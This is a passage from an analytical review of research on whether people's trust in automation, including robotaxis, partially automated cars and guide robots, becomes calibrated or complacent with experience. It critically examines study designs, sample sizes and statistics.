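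The objection is therefore right about what researchers need to show, but that doesn't mean the participants in these experiments were monitoring well. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the ideal monitoring strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task. Given the penalties in that task, this strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. The objection also doesn't easily explain the 11 students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment who did all the work of checking and got no benefit from it.

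Occasional checks work much less well in driving, because a car that drifts towards a barrier may hit it within seconds. The driver has to watch continuously or accept the risk. Suppose an hour without having to watch is worth $20 to the driver, and a crash costs everyone it affects $1 million in total. Not watching is then worthwhile only if the unwatched car would crash less than once in 50,000 hours.

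No driver can learn from experience whether a car is safe enough to leave unwatched. A car that needed help once every 1,000 hours on average would need it 50 times too often to be left unwatched, yet it would have a 61% chance of going 500 hours without needing any. A driver could reason as Moray and Inagaki recommend and still stop watching far too early, because the calculation depends on a failure rate the driver cannot know.

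### Failures in training and stated reliability

People check a machine more carefully after they have seen it fail. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments with the same kind of simulation, including one by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008. Between 21% and 75% of participants followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis, depending on the study. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks.

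Manzey and colleagues explain this with two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis by the aid raises trust a little and makes checking seem less necessary, and the saved effort is rewarding as long as nothing goes wrong. A failure has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one. They tested this with 88 students, some of whom saw the aid fail at the start. The critical failure came after five correct diagnoses for some students and after 20 for others. Overall, failures affected the students more than reliable operation did.

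Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training can still make people check more often, even if they don't take in what they see.

Drivers also learn from staged failures that the car can fail, but not how often it does. A driver who practised with ten staged failures would probably become warier of both safe and dangerous cars. The added caution may be useful where the law requires the driver to watch anyway, but it is not calibrated.

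A published failure rate could provide information that the staged failures leave out. *Warning Timing* points out that most experiments have given people either stated odds or experience. A robotaxi customer can have both, but the results of experiments that combine them are discouraging. Erev's participants increasingly chose the gamble even though they knew the odds of losing 20 shekels.

Plonsky and colleagues had groups of four play a repeated game after reading a full description of the payoffs. In one version, players chose a "reckless" option 91% of the time. It won 1 point 98% of the time and otherwise lost 60. That figure overstates the effect of experience, because once anyone in the group was reckless, the "responsible" option lost more on average than the reckless one. The other version is better evidence because it added an option that was riskier than the responsible one and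 slightly worse on average, whatever the other players did. This option usually won 2 points but lost 19 about a tenth of the time, and players still chose it 62% of the time.

People respond to what usually happens, so Plonsky and colleagues propose giving the careful option a benefit on ordinary days. At an Israeli nursing home during the COVID-19 pandemic, use of a contact-tracing app more than tripled when the app also began to save employees a little time each day, and use stayed high for at least four weeks.

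Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether people's trust becomes better calibrated as they see more of an AI system's work. They showed 418 British adults 15 skin-cancer predictions each, along with a score for how dependable each prediction was and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and earned a bonus if they were among the best at estimating the predictions' quality. The researchers expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases but found no evidence that it did. Warning people beforehand that blurring or rotating an image could change the AI's answer affected some measures of calibration but not others.

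This is weaker evidence against learning than it seems, because the participants never found out which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues also did not report the statistical models meant to track calibration from case to case, because the models did not work.

The study is more informative about resolution, or how much trust changes with the quality of the system. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the AI's actual performance, but only about 6% of the variation in trust itself. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the AI's quality. But average trust stayed near 70 out of 100 whichever set people saw, so the figures fit at least as well with the view that how closely trust matched performance depended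 mostly on which set people got.

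## Robotaxi passengers and pedestrians measured before and after

Researchers can't control how often a real robotaxi fails the way they can with a machine in a laboratory, but they can ask people how much they trust the cars before and after they ride in one or cross the road in front of one. Several of these studies come from a research group in Guangzhou, China, where the company Pony.ai runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat.

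### The first ride

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, recruited 30 people aged 18 to 36 who had never been in a driverless car. Each took a 40-minute ride of about 15 kilometres through Guangzhou in a Pony.ai taxi. Before and after the ride, they rated six statements about trust from 1 to 7, such as that they felt safe in the car and could confidently do something else instead of watching the traffic. Average trust rose by 0.74 points (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Among the 20 participants with a driving licence, the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

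None of the rides had a failure, and two experimenters sat in the car throughout. Wang and colleagues say that research still has to test how people react to real failures and to riding alone.

Part of the rise may come from the questionnaire's wording. Before the ride, one statement read "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle". Afterwards it read "I felt safe". Passengers first predicted how they would feel and then rated a ride that had just gone well, so they could truthfully give a higher rating the second time without having changed their minds about the next ride.

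A later experiment provides a check on this because its participants answered the "before" questions twice. In *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort*, Xie, Wang and He (2025) gave 16 newcomers two smooth driverless rides at least three days apart.

| When participants answered | Trust compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Before the first ride | 0 |
| After the first ride | +0.55 |
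| Before the second ride | +0.38 |
| After the second ride | +0.59 |

The fairest comparison is between the two "before" scores, because the wording is identical. The score rose by 0.38 between them (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.69), so about two-thirds of the first ride's effect remained when measured several days later with the original wording. The further rise during the second ride was not significant.

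A generous explanation is that newcomers learn from their first ride that a driverless car can get through half an hour of city traffic, which they may have doubted. A second ride adds little to this, and passengers learn little about crash risk from either one.

Xie and colleagues also asked whether people felt able to predict what the car would do. That rating rose by 1.46 points, much more than trust did, even though participants were meant to spend their half hour in the car watching documentaries, with a quiz at the end. On half of the rides, the researchers covered the part of the screen that showed the car's planned path. This made no significant difference, but with only 16 people, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects of the display.

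It is unclear how long the added trust lasts. Using driving simulators, Qu, Zhou and colleagues found in *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* that drivers' trust rose in the short term but had dropped four months later. These drivers had to take over from the car, so the result may not apply to passengers.

Riders in South Korea reacted much like those in Guangzhou. *The Impact of Robotaxi Service Experience on Perceived Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Park and Son, 2025) surveyed passengers of a free pilot service that ran between tourist sites in Gangneung in early 2023. On a scale from 1 (very safe) to 5 (very unsafe), their average rating went from 2.85 before the ride to 2.06 after, or roughly from "neutral" to "safe".

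Only 53 of the 105 riders gave usable answers, and none of them said they would refuse to use such a service in future. All of them had chosen to ride, and some riders who disliked it may be among the 52 without usable answers. Son is also the chief technology officer of the company that built the cars.

### What passengers react to during a ride

In *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues had 30 first-time passengers say aloud what they were thinking and rate their trust every two minutes, which can show changes during the ride that two ratings 40 minutes apart can't. The route length, seating, age range and ethics approval number all match the first-ride study, so these may be the same rides, and they don't count as independent confirmation.

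Trust went up and down in 16 people, rose in 11, fell in one and stayed the same in two. Twelve passengers gave 26 reasons for a fall in trust. One said the car had cut across a bus's path at a junction. Another complained that it didn't slow down going downhill, and a third compared it to a novice driver because it seemed to keep to the middle lane.

So passengers respond to how the car drives, and a car that drove visibly badly would presumably have earned less trust. Their reasons for losing trust ranged from cutting across a bus's path, which could cause a crash, to a preference for the middle lane, which is mostly a matter of style. When trust rose, passengers mostly mentioned smooth and cautious driving, but one was impressed that the car "must have gone through a lot of calculations" before it chose a lane, which a passenger can't observe.

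If these are the same rides, it is also unclear what counted as a failure, because the 2024 paper describes the rides as free of failures even though one passenger thought the car had cut off a bus.

According to *Trust in the wild*, by Guirado, Oum and colleagues, most research on attitudes to driverless cars relies on surveys about hypothetical situations or on small experiments with newcomers. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, instead interviewed 18 people in China who had taken anywhere from one to more than 100 robotaxi rides. The most frequent rider had stopped worrying that the car would run out of power or lose its signal, because neither had happened. Another had trusted the cars from her first ride because she hadn't heard of any accidents.

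Some of the interviewees' trust did vary with conditions, as calibrated trust should. They trusted the cars less in rain and avoided them in heavy traffic. But one man took the companies' suspension of service in extreme weather as a sign that the cars can't be relied on in difficult conditions. Deng and He suggest that such suspensions may reduce trust, even though they make the service safer.

The same man had expected the car to drive conservatively and was "really shocked" when it suddenly cut into another lane. This is one person's recollection, and none of these researchers deliberately exposed passengers to a driving failure.

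The closest evidence is an experiment in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), in which the car repeatedly gave people wrong explanations of its driving. Their sense of understanding why driverless cars make their decisions fell significantly, but no other measure changed significantly, including overall trust in such cars. The stable trust could reflect good judgement, since a car that explains itself badly may still drive well. It could also mean that general trust barely responds to errors. A before-and-after comparison of one group can't show which explanation is right. Feng raises the reverse possibility, that a car which converses well after a driving failure could win back acceptance before its driving has improved.

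### Crossing in front of robotaxis

Bystanders get different evidence than passengers do, because they mostly see whether the car stops for them. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had 33 local people repeatedly cross a two-way city street for 20 minutes, at a zebra crossing with no traffic light. Robotaxis shared the street with buses, trucks and ordinary cars. Pony.ai supplied an extra robotaxi that drove over the crossing repeatedly. It carried a safety driver who never intervened, although the researchers had told participants it was fully unmanned.

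Chang and colleagues conclude that trust rose, but they don't report by how much on average. In their model, timing (before or after the crossings) had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.2). It did interact significantly (p = 0.01) with a score for how receptive people were to dealing with driverless cars as pedestrians, for example how safe they felt crossing in front of one. Each extra point on that score was associated with 0.69 more trust before the crossings and 0.82 more after them.

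The result for timing alone is weak evidence about the average pedestrian. In a model like this, it normally describes a person with a receptivity score of zero, which is below the scale's minimum of 1.

The evidence for the interaction is weaker. Participants answered the receptivity questions only after crossing, in the same sitting as the second set of trust questions, so a good mood could have raised both scores. The published coefficient for the interaction is −0.31 with a standard error of 0.34, which would give a p-value of about 0.4, not the published 0.01. At least one of these figures is probably a misprint.

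Chang and colleagues also found that people trusted the cars more if they reported more careless crossing, such as stepping out without checking the traffic, or were less inclined to give way to vehicles. Their explanation is that the cars reward this behaviour. Stepping out carelessly in front of a human driver may cause a near miss, but the robotaxis in the experiment always responded safely. A careless pedestrian therefore sees the car stop many times, while one who waits for it to pass rarely does.

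If that is right, careless people's trust should have risen more than other people's during the 20 minutes. The researchers tested for this difference in their initial model, but it was not significant and they dropped it. With 33 participants, the study could have missed a real difference. Careless people did trust the cars more overall, including before the experiment began, so people who are relaxed about traffic may simply be relaxed about robotaxis too.

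The experiment can't show whether participants went on to take more risks. The researchers told them to cross as many times as possible, so faster crossings towards the end could be due to the instructions. Drone footage of the street might show whether people accepted smaller gaps as the session went on, but the paper analyses only the questionnaires. It also has no data on how participants crossed the following week, or in front of cars with human drivers. Feng argues that what people later delegate and monitor is stronger evidence of reliance than favourable ratings.

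### Cars that always yield

Game theory supports Chang and colleagues' explanation, even if their data are limited. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each would prefer the other to swerve. A driver who knows that the other always swerves has no reason to swerve. Roboticists worry about the same thing, which they call the freezing robot problem. Once people learn that a machine always stops, they walk in front of it whenever they like, and it makes no progress.

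Zhao and colleagues surveyed 493 people in Australia in 2022 (*Wait or cross?*, 2026). Respondents said they were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of driverless cars than in front of cars with human drivers, though their answers may differ from their behaviour at the kerb.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of a small one-person car that sometimes slowed down for them and sometimes kept going. For safety, the car moved at only 0.2 metres per second, the pedestrians had to take tiny steps, and an operator on board could cut the power. When the car and a pedestrian were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. Pedestrians became more likely to give way as they got closer.

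The operator had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. This is direct evidence that some people take more risks when they expect a machine to stop, at least when it is too slow to do much harm. But these pedestrians knew about the operator from their written instructions, so the result doesn't show that experience taught them to take more risks.

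A pedestrian who has learned that robotaxis stop will be right nearly every time. The exceptions are dangerous, and some happen even when the software works correctly. On a dry road, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 12 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard the instant someone steps out. If the person is only 10 metres away, the car will hit them at roughly 20 kilometres per hour.

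No pedestrian could learn from experience how rare the exceptions are. Soni and Fox measure how bad a collision is by the number of seconds of delay a person would accept to avoid it, and they would expect the figure for a real collision to be in the millions. If the figure is one million, stepping out to save five seconds is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below five in a million. By the rule of three, a pedestrian would need about 600,000 crossings without a collision to be 95% sure the chance is that low.

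### Would an unsafe car have produced the same rise?

Neither the first-ride study nor the pedestrian study can show whether experience produces calibrated trust or complacency, because neither included a less reliable car for comparison. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to estimate the risk of a crash. Their closest measure was a statement that the car provided more safety than human drivers, and they averaged the answers with five other ratings.

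The first rides were also far too short for crashes to expose an unsafe car. The 30 passengers covered about 280 miles between them. Even if the car had caused injury crashes at ten times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, there would have been a 99% chance of no injury crash in the whole study. Judging by the passengers who rated their trust every two minutes, riders would probably have trusted an unsafe car less if it braked and swerved a lot. If it drove smoothly, they would probably have trusted it as much as the car they rode in.

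*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing, and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, 2025) used a driving simulator to make the missing comparison, testing several levels of reliability. Putting passengers in a dangerous car on a public road would be unethical, but researchers could compare first-time riders of two fleets with different crash records, or ask riders the same questions before and after a software update that changed how well the cars drive.

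Researchers also depend on the operators for access to the cars. Pony.ai helped with the first-ride study and dispatched the extra car for the pedestrian study. Both papers report no conflict of interest. The company's help doesn't make the ratings false, but a company that knows researchers are coming has good reason to send a car that works well.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies offer free or discounted first rides to attract users, and Xie and colleagues advise operators to put more effort into first-time users. These rides would also raise trust in a bad fleet, unless its cars drove badly enough for a newcomer to notice on one trip.

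### When people start out too afraid

The case for such rides is stronger if people start with too little trust. Only 5% of American adults say they have ridden in a driverless car (Pew Research Center, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026), so most opinions about the cars don't come from riding in one. If a fleet's record is as good as Waymo's, a smooth ride can make a frightened person's trust more accurate, even though the ride itself is weak evidence that the cars are safe.

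It is harder to tell whether this happened in Guangzhou or Gangneung, because neither paper gives a crash rate for the cars to compare the ratings with. The change from "neutral" to "safe" in Gangneung was a correction only if the cars were safe.

Passengers also can't tell from pleasant rides when their trust has risen far enough. Xie and colleagues found that trust rose little after the first ride, which is mildly reassuring, but two rides are too few to show much about trust after a hundred.

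Too much trust is also more dangerous for pedestrians than for passengers. A passenger who trusts a robotaxi with a good safety record too much risks very little, because passengers have nothing to do, but a pedestrian with the same attitude may step in front of a car that can't stop in time. Using experience to reduce fear is therefore easier to justify for passengers than for pedestrians, and it is justified only where other evidence already shows that the fleet is safe.

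## Drivers observed over weeks of partial automation

If the driver of a partly automated car relaxes too much, nobody is left to catch the system's mistakes. To see whether this happens, researchers fit a car with cameras that record the driver, the dashboard and the road ahead, then lend it to a volunteer for a month or more to drive as their own. Trained analysts review the footage and note where the driver looks, whether a hand is on the wheel, and whether the driver is eating, texting or busy with something else.

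Observing drivers over weeks records what they do, whereas most of the robotaxi studies record how people rate the car. It also gives habits time to change. Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten commuters in a Tesla and found that they looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on, but the study lasted only a week.

### Three groups of Volvo drivers

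In 2020, IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of 20 people who each borrowed a car for a month. Ten drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front. The other ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that steers as well. IIHS later found that analysts had miscoded some of the Volvo footage. According to the correction at the top of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The researchers left the Range Rover out of the revised paper.

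In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) re-analysed data from those ten Volvo drivers (group A) together with data from 19 new ones. Volvo had meanwhile updated the software twice. Group B drove after the first update, which kept the automatic steering engaged in more places. Group C drove after the second, which made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent. The table shows the share of highway driving time that drivers spent on tasks needing their eyes and a hand, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

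| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In group B, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist were 4.4 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 15.8). In group A they were 3.3 times as high, but this increase was not quite statistically significant (0.96 to 11.2). Group C's odds with Pilot Assist changed little (ratio 0.91, interval 0.69 to 1.21), but in the first two weeks they were already 2.25 times as high as in manual driving.

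The figure of 17 in IIHS's correction seems to come from a comparison with manual driving, not with the first two weeks of Pilot Assist use. In the later analysis, group A's odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist in weeks 3 and 4 were 17 times as high as in manual driving and 9.6 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

All of these ratios for groups A and B rest on very little driving. In the footage the researchers analysed, group A's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of 1.6 hours in the first two weeks and 1.0 hour in the last two. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that last hour, or less than four minutes in total. Group B's total for the last two weeks was 0.6 hours. Its drivers spent about nine minutes of that on distracting tasks, nearly all of them things like eating and grooming, so one or two people eating breakfast could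 account for much of the time.

If these drivers relaxed because of their experience with Pilot Assist, that experience was 10 to 15 minutes each on the highway, which is too short to learn how often a system fails.

Group C is harder to explain, because its drivers were inattentive from the first fortnight. Some of that inattention may not have come from growing used to the system. The researchers had recruited people who drove a lot on highways, and they emphasised the system's benefits when training this group, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. The published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people who drive a lot where the system works well may become distracted sooner.

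Another possibility is that group C went through a short cautious phase. Its drivers averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, at least eight times as much as the others. If caution wears off within an hour or so of use, they would have lost it in the first few days, and a two-week average would hide the change.

The first software update allows a rough comparison of the kind the robotaxi studies lacked. The researchers recruited and trained groups A and B in the same way, but group A's steering dropped out more often. Both groups became more distracted, by broadly similar amounts, whereas group A should have stayed more alert if drivers' attention had followed the quality of the steering. This is only a hint that drivers would have relaxed with a worse system too, because the comparison is based on so little driving.

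### What Tesla drivers learned from the alarm

For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot checked a driver's attention only by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it sensed none for a while, the screen showed a silent reminder with a flashing light. If the driver didn't respond within about 15 seconds, the car beeped. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and locked Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

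The drivers set off 3,858 alerts, and 98% of these ended at the silent stage.

| Alerts per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminder only | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated beyond the silent stage | 4.2 | 1.5 |

By the fourth week, drivers got 26% more reminders but let 64% fewer of them escalate. They ended a silent reminder about 0.4 seconds sooner than in the first week. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long to put one back (about 2.8 seconds), and once the alert stopped, they let go again about a second sooner. Drivers had their hands on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week and 43% in the fourth. They also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities around the silent reminders.

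These drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before it beeped. This is good learning if the test is whether a different system would have produced different behaviour, since a shorter interval would presumably have taught them to respond sooner. But they had learned about the alarm, whose timing has little to do with whether there is a stopped lorry ahead.

The difference lies in the feedback. Each driver received an average of 276 alerts, roughly one every three miles, and a slow response had unpleasant consequences within seconds. The 14 drivers could therefore learn about the alarm from thousands of alerts, but they could expect no such experience with the danger it was meant to prevent, because even at Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers on city streets, their combined 12,161 miles would produce only about 0.05 injury crashes.

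The alarm was a poor measure of attention in other ways too. Drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel when about half of the silent reminders began. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the screen. Drivers looked at the road and mirrors 77% of the time just before a silent reminder and 56% of the time during it.

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so this apparent improvement is better evidence about that driver than about drivers in general.

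The analysts coded only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after each one, so the study doesn't show how distracted people were over a whole trip. IIHS acknowledges in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that the effect on safety is hard to measure. Long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, and the drivers had replaced some long lapses with a larger number of short ones.

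### Drivers who stayed selective

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a University of Utah study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) followed 30 people new to partial automation who each drove one of five Level 2 cars to work for six to eight weeks.

Before and after those weeks, the drivers took a test on two stretches of highway. They responded to a simple signal while driving, and slower responses were taken as a sign that they were paying more attention to the road. At first they appeared to pay more attention with the automation on than when driving manually. After practice, attention under automation had fallen significantly on the easier highway. Recordings of the drivers' brain activity showed no such decline.

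Moray and Inagaki's objection implies that paying less attention on an easy road isn't necessarily complacency. Whether these drivers were right to relax depends on how often their cars would have needed help on that road, which the test didn't measure.

In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) added a control that the Volvo and Tesla studies lacked by telling each driver to commute without the automation on one randomly chosen day a week. The analysts also covered the part of their monitors that showed whether the automation was on, so that it couldn't influence their coding.

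The control matters because drivers choose when to switch the system on. They tend to drive manually in heavy traffic or bad weather, when they are less likely to pick up a phone. Drivers texted more with the automation on than when they chose to drive manually, but not significantly more than on days when they weren't allowed to use it. Their phone use rose from week to week either way. Signs of fatigue were also about as common on the control days. Cooper and colleagues point out that a video of someone asleep in a moving car doesn't show whether the same person would have fallen asleep in an ordinary car and left the road.

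This weakens the Volvo comparison between Pilot Assist and manual driving, since the Volvo drivers drove manually only when they chose to. It doesn't as easily explain why distraction with Pilot Assist increased over the month, unless drivers also became choosier about when to use it.

The result also does not rule out an effect of the automation. Thirty drivers may be too few to detect a moderate difference between the conditions. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, which could explain the whole upward trend in texting. And drivers who get used to texting while the car steers may carry the habit over to the control day, which would make the two conditions look alike even if the automation were the cause.

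One measure did worsen over the weeks, as drivers who got warnings for failing to hold the wheel or watch the road began getting them more often (p = 0.002). Some drivers got almost two a minute and treated them as a nuisance, silencing them with a touch of the wheel. Drivers also told Strayer and colleagues that they had become more comfortable letting their minds wander.

Yet the same drivers said they were aware of the risks, and their behaviour partly supports this. They used the automation more than 70% of the time on the highway, but less in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks. Adjusting their use in this way shows the temporal specificity that Lee and See require of well-calibrated trust, at least for conditions a driver can see. It doesn't help when the road looks easy just before the system makes a mistake.

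### Owners and newer systems

People who borrow a car for a month know that researchers are watching, but owners use their cars for years, and some have spoken frankly about what they do. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Some described driving hands-free for long stretches with Autopilot and deliberately defeating the steering-wheel sensor. One rarely held the wheel because "I know that it's safe". Experience isn't the only cause of misuse, however. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera note in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that other interviewees used the system in unsafe situations because they were inexperienced or unsure of its limits.

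Failures that drivers can feel reduce their reliance. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a driver recalls the car braking for no reason on an interstate, from 80 miles per hour to about 40, and says they then stopped using the system for about a month. A driver feels nothing when the system misses something that turns out not to matter, such as debris in the next lane.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. According to *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), which reuses them, the researchers recruited people through social media, which probably brought in more enthusiasts than typical owners. But Reuters' *Many U.S. drivers treat partially automated cars as self-driving* (2022) reported similar answers from an IIHS survey, in which regular users of three companies' systems said they were more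 likely to eat or text with the system on.

A much larger set of recordings shows drivers supervising partial automation and responding to how it drove. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from partial automation, from 364 drivers and 99 car models. They studied 6,206 takeovers on city streets and faster roads, leaving out those where the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off. Takeovers were also more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted.

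In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision fell further in the next five seconds. A driver who waits for the system to react before stepping in therefore has less room than it may seem. The drivers were not necessarily late, though, because a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect.

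The clips aren't enough to determine whether drivers become complacent. They come from moments when someone took over, so they leave out hazards that both the driver and the system missed. Wang and Zhou also didn't examine whether individual drivers took longer to intervene as they gained experience.

### From distraction to danger

None of these studies shows that drivers crashed more as they relaxed. The samples are far too small to show this, so the researchers measure phone use, eating and glances. Reagan and colleagues concede that eating while the car steers should be safer than eating while steering, other things being equal, though nobody has demonstrated it.

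In the first two weeks, group C's drivers were distracted 31.8% of the time with Pilot Assist and 15.2% without it. If we count only crashes that happen while the driver is distracted, a rough calculation shows that the system would have to cut the risk of each distracted minute by more than half to keep crashes from increasing. It might do that on a clear highway but not on a road with confusing lane markings. In 2020, IIHS said that neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown a safety benefit from adding automatic steering to adaptive cruise control.

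The systems have also changed. The Volvos dated from 2017, and the Teslas ran software from 2021 and 2022. Drivers of both had to keep their hands on the wheel, whereas some current systems allow hands-free driving on certain roads and others change lanes or handle junctions. More capable systems could make drivers safer while giving them fewer reasons to pay attention, so the older results may overstate or understate today's danger.

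### Whether cameras keep drivers watching

A camera that watches the driver's face is the obvious remedy for an alarm that responds only to the steering wheel. AAA compared the two on a toll road in southern California. According to its *Driver Monitoring Fact Sheet* (2022), AAA researchers pretended to be distracted for ten minutes at a time in four popular models. When they took their hands off the wheel and looked down at the centre console, cars with cameras alerted them 51 seconds sooner than cars that monitored the wheel. AAA's *Face It* reports that the camera systems allowed 2.25 minutes of distraction in a ten-minute drive, while the steering-wheel systems allowed up to 5.65 minutes without a break. Neither kind shut itself off after repeated warnings.

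Cameras therefore detect inattention sooner. AAA's test can't show whether they also stop drivers from becoming less attentive over weeks, because the researchers were only acting inattentive. A fair test would lend similar drivers the same car with and without the camera for a month or more. Mueller and colleagues' Teslas had cameras facing the driver, but Autopilot didn't yet use them for monitoring. In the Utah study, only one of the 30 drivers had a car that tracked the driver's eyes.

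There is reason to expect drivers to learn a camera's timing too. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, after two fatal crashes. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), its investigators found that a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert. A driver could therefore look away repeatedly without setting it off, much as the Tesla drivers nudged the wheel. The camera also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

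Yet Ford's systems were among the better ones. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that none of 14 systems met all of its requirements for monitoring drivers, but that Ford's came very close. The software IIHS tested may have differed from that in the crashed cars, but a system can pass most checks for noticing a covered camera or an averted face and still let inattention build up over several minutes. The NTSB wants national performance standards and monitoring systems that assess the pattern of glances over a longer period, which would make the quick glance less useful.

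How a system responds to manual steering may also affect whether drivers stay engaged. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly use partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop steering. Drivers of the systems that stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. Both pairs include a system that allows hands-free driving and one that doesn't, so that difference alone can't explain the result. The answers are self-reported, and people who buy Teslas may differ from people who buy Nissans. Still, the steering design could plausibly explain the result, because drivers who have to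 switch the steering back on after every small correction have a good reason to stop making them.

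## Experiments and field studies with service robots

Researchers can safely let a slow robot fail in front of people, but they can't put passengers in a dangerous car to see whether they notice the danger. Robot studies can therefore compare people who encounter a reliable machine with people who encounter an unreliable one, a comparison that most of the studies of robotaxis and borrowed cars lacked.

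### A guide robot in a smoke-filled hallway

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building after it had guided them badly. The volunteers, mostly college students, thought they had come to follow the robot to a conference room and read an article there. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it.

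In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot guided 26 participants to a conference room, half of them well and half badly. When it guided badly, it led people into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice before reaching the right one. Once a participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the robot, now brightly lit, with white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants, including those it had guided badly, followed the robot rather than leaving through the doorway they had used to come in, which was marked with exit signs.

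This result fails the test of calibration set out at the start, because just as many people followed the bad robot as the good one. But the groups were small, so even if 21% of people would refuse to follow a robot that had guided them badly, there would still be a 5% chance that all 13 participants would follow it.

The researchers then tried other failures on the remaining 16 of their 42 volunteers. In one version, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told participants it had broken down. They still followed it in the emergency. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in and no visible exit. Most people still didn't leave the way they had entered, and some tried to go where the robot was pointing. This was only a handful of people, because the 16 volunteers were divided among several conditions.

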